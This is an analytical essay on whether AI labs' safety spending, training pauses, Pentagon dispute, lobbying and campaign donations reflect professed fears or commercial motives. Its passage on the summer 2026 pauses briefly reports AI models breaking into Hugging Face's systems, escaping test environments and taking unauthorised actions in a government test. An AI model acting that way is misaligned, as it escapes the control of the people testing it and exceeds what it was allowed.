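In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, a former DeepMind researcher. The team had four years to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, largely by building an AI that could do alignment research. OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured. The commitment appeared expensive, because OpenAI could have used the same chips to run ChatGPT or train its successors.

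The words "by then" made OpenAI's promise smaller than it sounded. OpenAI also did not say clearly whether the safety team would get the promised amount every year or only once, to spread over four years. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing in the first year and doubles its supply every year. Over four years it can use 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units. If the safety team gets 20 units every year, it receives 80, or about 5 per cent of the total. If it gets 20 units only once, its share is about 1.3 per cent.

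Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the work, that the Superalignment team never got close to the promised 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike and Sutskever both resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he then joined Anthropic. Sutskever has not given safety as his reason for leaving.

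OpenAI's leaders professed much the same fears in May 2024 as in July 2023, so the fears alone cannot explain how they treated the team. One explanation is that chips had become more valuable, because ChatGPT was growing quickly and any chip Leike's researchers used was unavailable to paying customers. Another is that the team lost its protector when Sutskever lost his influence by voting to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Both may be true, and neither implies that the original promise was insincere, although a company that expected to keep it would probably have specified how much computing it was promising.

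Some of the people who left risked more for their beliefs than the company did. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the arrival of AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he understood that he would lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares, but he could not have known that when he refused. He later founded the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect advanced AI to be extremely dangerous.

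The departures have continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several people who had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who had led the company's work on mission alignment.

### The pauses of summer 2026

By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that governments had not yet replaced the pledges with anything lasting.

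Two of the four then paused anyway. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an internal test. Separately, OpenAI concluded on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might be capable of critically dangerous cyberattacks. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

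Anthropic had taken the opposite position four days earlier, when it said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. At the end of August it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

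Altman and Amodei profess different hopes for the future and had once fallen out badly. Yet they made similar decisions within weeks of similar accidents, which suggests that the accidents mattered more than the differences in their beliefs. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. TechSpot wondered how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced the company. The government had already shown in June that it could intervene, when the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security.

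Meta provides a partial comparison. It had also reported that its models escaped from test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), yet OpenAI was the only leading lab to have disclosed a pause before Anthropic did. This slightly favours the view that the leaders' fears influenced the decisions to pause. But Meta's models were less capable, so its managers may have had less to fear, and companies can pause work without telling anyone.

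### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the company has put off pretraining from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast collection of text and other data. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

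Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The financial cost is less clear. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's sales over six weeks are nearly $8 billion, but it can keep selling its existing models during the pause. If the new model would have raised sales by a tenth, the pause delays about $800 million in sales. The cost may be lower still if Anthropic was not ready to begin pretraining. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders would need Anthropic's schedule from before the decision to tell whether the pause changed its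 plans.

Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened that day, adding about $100 billion to the value of a company worth nearly $1.5 trillion. The delay may not have caused the rise, since there were rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in using AI to break encryption. Investors may also have thought that better security made a disaster, or strict regulation, less likely. Whether the delay was a sacrifice depends on whether the people who chose it expected to lose something, and Amodei could not have been sure how the market would respond.

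Amodei had other reasons to act. Days before Anthropic's listing on 19 November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. These critics belong to the movement from which Anthropic recruited many of its researchers. Amodei says openly that a good reputation helps with hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top". If it works as he describes, caution helps Anthropic compete for staff, so a cautious decision is weaker evidence that its leaders are willing to lose money.

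A follower of Bostrom's 2003 argument would find a six-week delay surprisingly short. If the future lasts a billion years and is otherwise likely to go well, waiting six weeks is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about one part in nine billion. Someone who cared only about this calculation would wait for years. Anthropic's leaders must therefore also be considering something else, most likely their competitors.

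Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on LessWrong, illustrates this with an example in which superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60 per cent chance if somebody else does. Stopping altogether would leave humanity with the 60 per cent chance. If we extend his example by giving Anthropic an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70 per cent. If a delay raises the chance of a good outcome under Anthropic from 80 to 83 per cent but lowers its chance of being first from 50 to 45 per cent, the overall chance becomes 0.45 × 0.83 + 0.55 × 0.6, or just over 70 per cent, which is barely an improvement. If the delay lowers Anthropic's chance of being first to 40 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 69 per cent, so Anthropic should not delay.

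A sincere believer in Amodei's position would therefore slow down a little but no further, as would an executive who wanted a reputation for caution without losing the lead. The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that Anthropic is safer than its competitors, which its founders have a strong motive to believe.

The delay will probably postpone dangerous capabilities only slightly, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Lifland has more hope for a second measure, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. If that rule applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would postpone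 the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would add about two months and three and a half to five months respectively.

These estimates measure the delay's effect on the world, which is a poor guide to how much Anthropic gave up. A company can give up six weeks of its lead and gain humanity only two days. The six weeks matter more for judging motive, provided the company really gave them up.

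Anthropic's decision to delay model training does not show what future its staff want. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, mentions an Axios report that some employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems. Amodei has rejected the idea and disputed the reporting. Someone who hoped for such a handover would also want the next model to be well aligned first, so they could support the delay as readily as someone who wanted people to stay in charge.

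### METR's measure of Anthropic's speed

Anthropic delayed a model after a year in which its research had become much faster. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on performance, computing and headcount. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

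According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other labs. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain it.

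If the central figure is right, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at its former pace in the past year. If all its research had stopped for six weeks, it would have lost about three months of that progress and would still be far ahead of its old schedule. The company is therefore moving much faster than before while asking the industry to slow down. Amodei acknowledges a tension between leading the field and accelerating it, and thinks Anthropic's record justifies trying to do both. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that racing to a "top" that is still far too low, while also racing to superintelligence, is a bad bargain.

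Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would keep such information secret if it feared a dangerous race or if it wanted to protect valuable trade secrets, and readers of the redacted report cannot tell which motive led to the redactions.

METR was more critical of how Anthropic had applied its own rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress only in November. This may have been an honest disagreement about weak evidence. Still,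 a company that sets its own threshold and decides when it has reached it can easily give itself the benefit of the doubt, even if its leaders fear the risks.

### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's most openly costly decision was its refusal in early 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Claude models without restriction. The company wanted assurances that Claude would not control fully autonomous weapons or help with mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon would not accept limits, and Anthropic lost its contract, which was worth up to $200 million.

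The contract was a small part of the cost, since Anthropic takes in $200 million in little more than a day at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The government's retaliation was more serious. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which discourages military contractors from using the company's products. An appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September, though a court in California had already found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

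Commercial motives don't explain this refusal well. Anthropic was planning to sell shares that year and had good reason to avoid a public fight with its own government. It may have hoped to impress employees and customers, but it could hardly have counted on that to make up for the loss.

However, Amodei's stated reasons had little to do with the far future. He argued that present models are not reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision, and that mass surveillance of citizens is incompatible with democracy. Many people who have never heard of longtermism agree with him. He also was not refusing military work in general. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, he was asked whether Claude had played a part in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use would not have crossed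 the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

Google signed the kind of military deal that Anthropic refused, although Alex Turner tried to stop Google from doing so. Hassabis talks about colonising the galaxy far more readily than Amodei does, but he works for a large public company that he does not control. Amodei and his co-founders could refuse without an owner's permission.

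## Lobbying, campaign money and public argument

An AI company can change its own safety policy but not a law, so a lab that asks for strict regulation is offering to give up some control. A founder who feared extinction might do this. A founder who cared only about profit would usually want weak rules, or rules that cost competitors more. Since 2024, lawmakers in California and Washington have made the companies choose between these positions several times.

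### How the two camps entered politics

Effective accelerationism never became a lobby. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, runs a company that designs chips for AI, and the movement reached politics mostly through richer supporters. In 2023 Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, both put its abbreviation, "e/acc", in their Twitter profiles. That December Andreessen's business partner, Ben Horowitz, announced that their firm would support candidates who favoured new technology and oppose those who wanted to choke it off. Andreessen and Horowitz both endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. They complained about Joe Biden's approach to AI, but also about his treatment of cryptocurrency and a proposed tax on unrealised investment gains, which any venture capitalist might have opposed, whatever they thought of effective accelerationism.

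After Trump won, he made David Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks, another venture capitalist, had worked with Thiel and Musk at PayPal. The policy e/acc favoured had reached the White House, but Sacks talks about beating China rather than about e/acc's philosophy of thermodynamics. An investor with shares in AI companies could favour the same policy without having heard of Verdon.

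Effective altruists had become involved earlier and with less publicity. By 2023 Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows in congressional offices to work on subjects including AI. It had also funded the Center for AI Safety, which published a one-sentence statement in May 2023 ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not commit its signatories to any action, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed it.

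### SB 1047

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's sponsors. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. If a developer failed to take reasonable care and its model caused a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage, the state could have sued.

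| Company or investor | Position on SB 1047 | What the professed belief predicts | What commercial interest predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought weaker enforcement, then gave cautious support | Support | Opposition, or a weaker bill |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Support | Opposition |
| Google | Opposed | Support, if Hassabis had decided | Opposition |
| Meta | Opposed | Nothing either way | Opposition |
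| Musk, for xAI | Supported | Support | Opposition, unless competitors lost more |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Opposition | Opposition |

The conflict between belief and conduct is clearest at OpenAI. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a federal agency to license powerful models. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, opposed California's SB 1047 because it might slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and because he thought such rules should be federal. Congress was nowhere near passing anything comparable, so defeating the bill would leave no binding rule for the time being, though a person who fears extinction could still sincerely prefer a federal law to a state one. Former employees Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders complained publicly that Altman kept calling for regulation and then opposed it when it arrived. More than 100 current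 and former employees of the leading labs supported the bill, against the position of most of their employers.

Anthropic's position lay between the two predictions. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill only if Wiener removed a planned agency and most of the state's power to act before harm occurred. Wiener accepted many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. The letter went further than a company trying to avoid regulation needed to go, but a company that put safety far above everything else would hardly have asked for less enforcement.

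Musk had called for AI regulation for years, and xAI was training models large enough for the bill to cover, so his support is a fairly good example of someone backing rules that would bind him. But he was also suing OpenAI at the time and had a smaller business to lose. Andreessen Horowitz's opposition doesn't show whether belief or financial interest drove it, because an accelerationist and an investor in AI start-ups would both have opposed the bill.

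California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their cost rather than by the risks of how people used them.

### SB 53 and the charge of regulatory capture

Wiener tried again in 2025 with a less strict bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it. It leaves out the earlier bill's audits and liability for catastrophes. Large developers must publish their safety policies, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

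Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they already followed certain federal or European arrangements. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so it gave up little by supporting a law that required one, while a competitor with no policy would have had to write one.

That difference is the basis of the charge that safety advocacy is regulatory capture. Andreessen made the argument in a June 2023 essay, borrowing the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "Baptists and bootleggers", in which Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on principle and bootleggers wanted the ban because it was good for business. Andreessen casts sincere believers in AI risk as the Baptists and executives who would profit from regulation that keeps out competitors as the bootleggers. He argues that the bootleggers usually get what they want,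 so the believers can end up serving a cartel.

In October 2025 Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and harming start-ups. 404 Media reports that he also accused the company of having an agenda to bring in "Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states. When Sacks mocked someone for calling Anthropic one of the good guys, Musk replied "Indeed". A year earlier Musk had supported a stricter bill than the one Anthropic was now backing.

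Rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors because the cost of complying does not rise in proportion to revenue. If the paperwork for a safety law cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it, while one with $100 million would spend a fifth and might give up. SB 53 largely avoids this problem by requiring only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols. SB 1047 had also exempted cheaper models, though start-ups that built on Meta's free models had some reason to worry that Meta would stop releasing them.

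A better reply to the capture theory is that Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, when they should have welcomed it if it would have shut out newcomers. A defender of the theory can answer that Anthropic hoped to gain on those three in particular, because it was already doing much of what the bill required. That may be true of Anthropic, but it does not apply to the wider safety movement. The Center for AI Safety, which sponsored SB 1047, organised the coalition that declared Anthropic an unsafe lab just before the company's shares went on sale. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had himself faced the charge of self-interest in 2024, because he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and might have won business from the bill's audits. He gave up his stake and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same with theirs.

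Anthropic's position also made an enemy of the administration. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), issued a week after Sacks's attack, Amodei strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance's recent comments on AI but did not withdraw his support for SB 53. 404 Media thought he was trying to calm investors.

### Pre-emption

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to pre-empt state AI laws by putting a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI into Trump's main budget bill. Anthropic opposed the ban, and Andreessen Horowitz was among its supporters. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July, after Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, abandoned a compromise because she wanted states to be able to protect children online. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court instead.

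For someone who fears extinction, a strict federal law would be better than a patchwork of state laws, so that fear is a reason to oppose federal pre-emption only when nothing strong replaces the state rules. Public First Action, the main political group on the safety side, takes this position, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). It also wants more public visibility into AI companies and, like Amodei, export controls on chips, a policy that fits both the fear of extinction and Anthropic's commercial interest.

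The accelerationists' demand for a national rulebook fits their doctrine less well. E/acc's objections to central steering are a case for letting 50 states experiment rather than having Washington write a single set of rules. Companies that sell the same model everywhere would prefer one set of rules to 50, especially a light one. An accelerationist could reply that 50 states will produce more regulation in total. Even so, the demand follows more directly from commercial interest than from the philosophy.

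### The super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The first big one for AI, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it had more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that the PAC wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws.

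Public First followed a few months later. One of its leaders is Brad Carson, the former congressman who dissented at Faggella's symposium. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Its February announcement mentioned cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and AI systems acting outside their users' control (Anthropic 2026). The company specified that neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate (Anthropic 2026). This restriction probably matters less than it seems, because if Anthropic's money pays for the group's public education, other donors' money can go to elections. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

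Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours AI regulation (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026). Anthropic also set up a conventional PAC, AnthroPAC, to which employees can each give up to $5,000 a year for candidates of both parties (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026).

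These sums were small for the donors. Anthropic earns $40 million in about five hours. Amodei's $1 million is around 0.005 per cent of the value of the average founder's shares at the listing price, and the $25 million that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future is less than 0.1 per cent of the value of his stake in OpenAI. Donors this wealthy could easily spend that much on a conviction or on protecting an investment.

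Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) attributes all of this spending to commercial motives. The centre, which campaigns for limits on political money, counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors. It argues that they are copying the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily in 2024 to elect allies and intimidate critics. Profit may well explain why each donor gave, but it less easily explains why the two largest start-ups, which sell similar products to similar customers, financed opposite sides.

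Donations by OpenAI's employees are even harder to explain by profit. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that the employees who donated most had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores and groups backing him. Bores was a New York candidate whom Brockman's super PAC was trying to defeat. Stricter rules would presumably not have raised the value of the employees' shares. Anthropic's staff gave the same way as their chief executive, but this is less informative because their convictions and their employer's interests aligned.

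According to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim 2026), the Brockmans had promised Leading the Future $50 million. At the end of September 2026, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to pay the second half, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, credits the staff with forcing his decision. As in 2023, employees were hard to ignore because OpenAI could not easily replace them.

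### Alex Bores and the New York primary

Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) gives a slightly lower total for the race, $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all primaries.

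Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. If Leading the Future wanted to keep a supporter of regulation out of Congress, it failed. The defeat might still have been worth the money if the aim was to warn other politicians against writing such laws, as the crypto industry had done. Bores thought the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

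Leading the Future then became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes a strategy of giving modest sums to near-certain winners, which earns goodwill and improves a group's record of victories. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, although he had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. That spending is easier to explain as a lobbying effort to gain access to a likely winner than as an expression of accelerationist belief.

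Not all of Leading the Future's spending is visible. Bot Mutiny, summarising Sledge's analysis, reports that the group routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

### The November results

The table lists the main races that the two networks' candidates could plausibly have lost. The results come from Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), and most of the amounts come from White and Stan.

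| Race | Candidate | Network and spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future, for, $3.2–4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana 1st | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future, for, $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future, for, $509,000 in the primary | Lost |
| Florida 25th | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future, for; Public First backed his opponent | Won |
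| Colorado 8th | Gabe Evans (R) | Public First, against, $600,000 | Lost |
| California 11th | Scott Wiener (D) | Public First, for, $3 million to an allied super PAC | Won |
| Alabama 2nd | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First, for, $960,000 in the primary | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First, for, $263,000 in the primary | Won |

Public First also backed Democrats who won in Ohio and Pennsylvania and two Republicans who lost in Texas. The author of SB 1047 and SB 53 is on his way to Congress, and the industry's largest bet of the general election failed.

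But the Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and party explains these results better than AI does. Excluding Wiener's race, where his main opponent was another Democrat, the table and the four extra races include 11 contests with a Republican candidate, and the Republican lost ten of them. The candidate whom Public First supported or Leading the Future opposed won only seven of the 11. Two newer groups that want tougher rules, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, targeted 11 candidates, who all lost, but nearly all of them were Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

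Polls differ on how much AI mattered to voters. In one, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more people named other factors, such as corruption and the cost of living (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*). In another, which let people name any issue, fewer than 0.5 per cent put AI or data centres first (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). Evidently, many voters disliked AI but did not choose a senator because of it.

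The safety side also had more money than its opponents. Gage counts $44.4 million from groups that want tougher rules and $27.9 million from the industry's side. Some of the $44.4 million came from teachers' unions and Democratic donors, who worry about jobs and about who controls AI. Beliefs about humanity's cosmic future had little to do with that part of the coalition, which may become the larger part as AI becomes an ordinary political issue.

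Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a federal law early in 2027 with mandatory testing and only narrow pre-emption, though Trump would have to sign it. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is playing for 2028. Sacks's side has another vehicle too, since executives at his venture capital firm are among the directors of a political group called Innovation Council Action, as Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) mention in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*

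### "Doomers", data centres and the missing cosmos

In the 2000s, people who expected oil to run out called themselves doomers, and the word later became an internet joke about gloomy young men. Around 2023, accelerationists on Twitter began to use it, along with "decel", for anyone who thought AI might cause a catastrophe. Newspapers picked it up during the fight over Altman's dismissal, and government officials later used it too. In August 2025, Sacks said the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong, because no single company had pulled far ahead of the others.

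The insult "doomer" describes a temperament, so someone who uses it need not discuss the evidence. It also groups Yudkowsky, who wants to ban advanced AI, with Amodei, who builds it. An investor can use it to present a dispute about liability or audits as one between optimists and pessimists. The other side uses "accelerationist" in a similar way, which can make an executive who wants one federal rulebook sound as if he wants machines to replace humans.

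Neither camp campaigned on humanity's cosmic future. The super PACs' affiliates have names like Jobs and Democracy, Defending Our Values, Think Big and American Mission. Some of Leading the Future's advertisements against Bores attacked his former employer, the data company Palantir, over its work for the immigration authorities. In Kansas, an industry group promoted AI by warning that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it for their own benefit. The industry's case to legislators is mostly about abundance, jobs and China. Its opponents talk about children, electricity bills and data centres. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat Graham after nicknaming her "Data Center Darline".

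Extinction does come up in political arguments about AI. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, called AI "the existential crisis of our time" and wanted a ban on superintelligence. But he was warning people about a threat to their own lives, and a voter could agree with him without having any view on settling other galaxies.

The lack of any mention of humanity's cosmic future is weak evidence of what the donors believe, because lobbyists say whatever will persuade their listeners. A longtermist who thought that humanity's whole future depended on a Senate seat would still pay for advertisements about electricity bills if those won more votes, and an investor with no beliefs about the future could have paid for the same ones.

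Musk was one of the few people to mention space. On election night, voters voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and he said that data centres in orbit were "looking pretty appealing right now".
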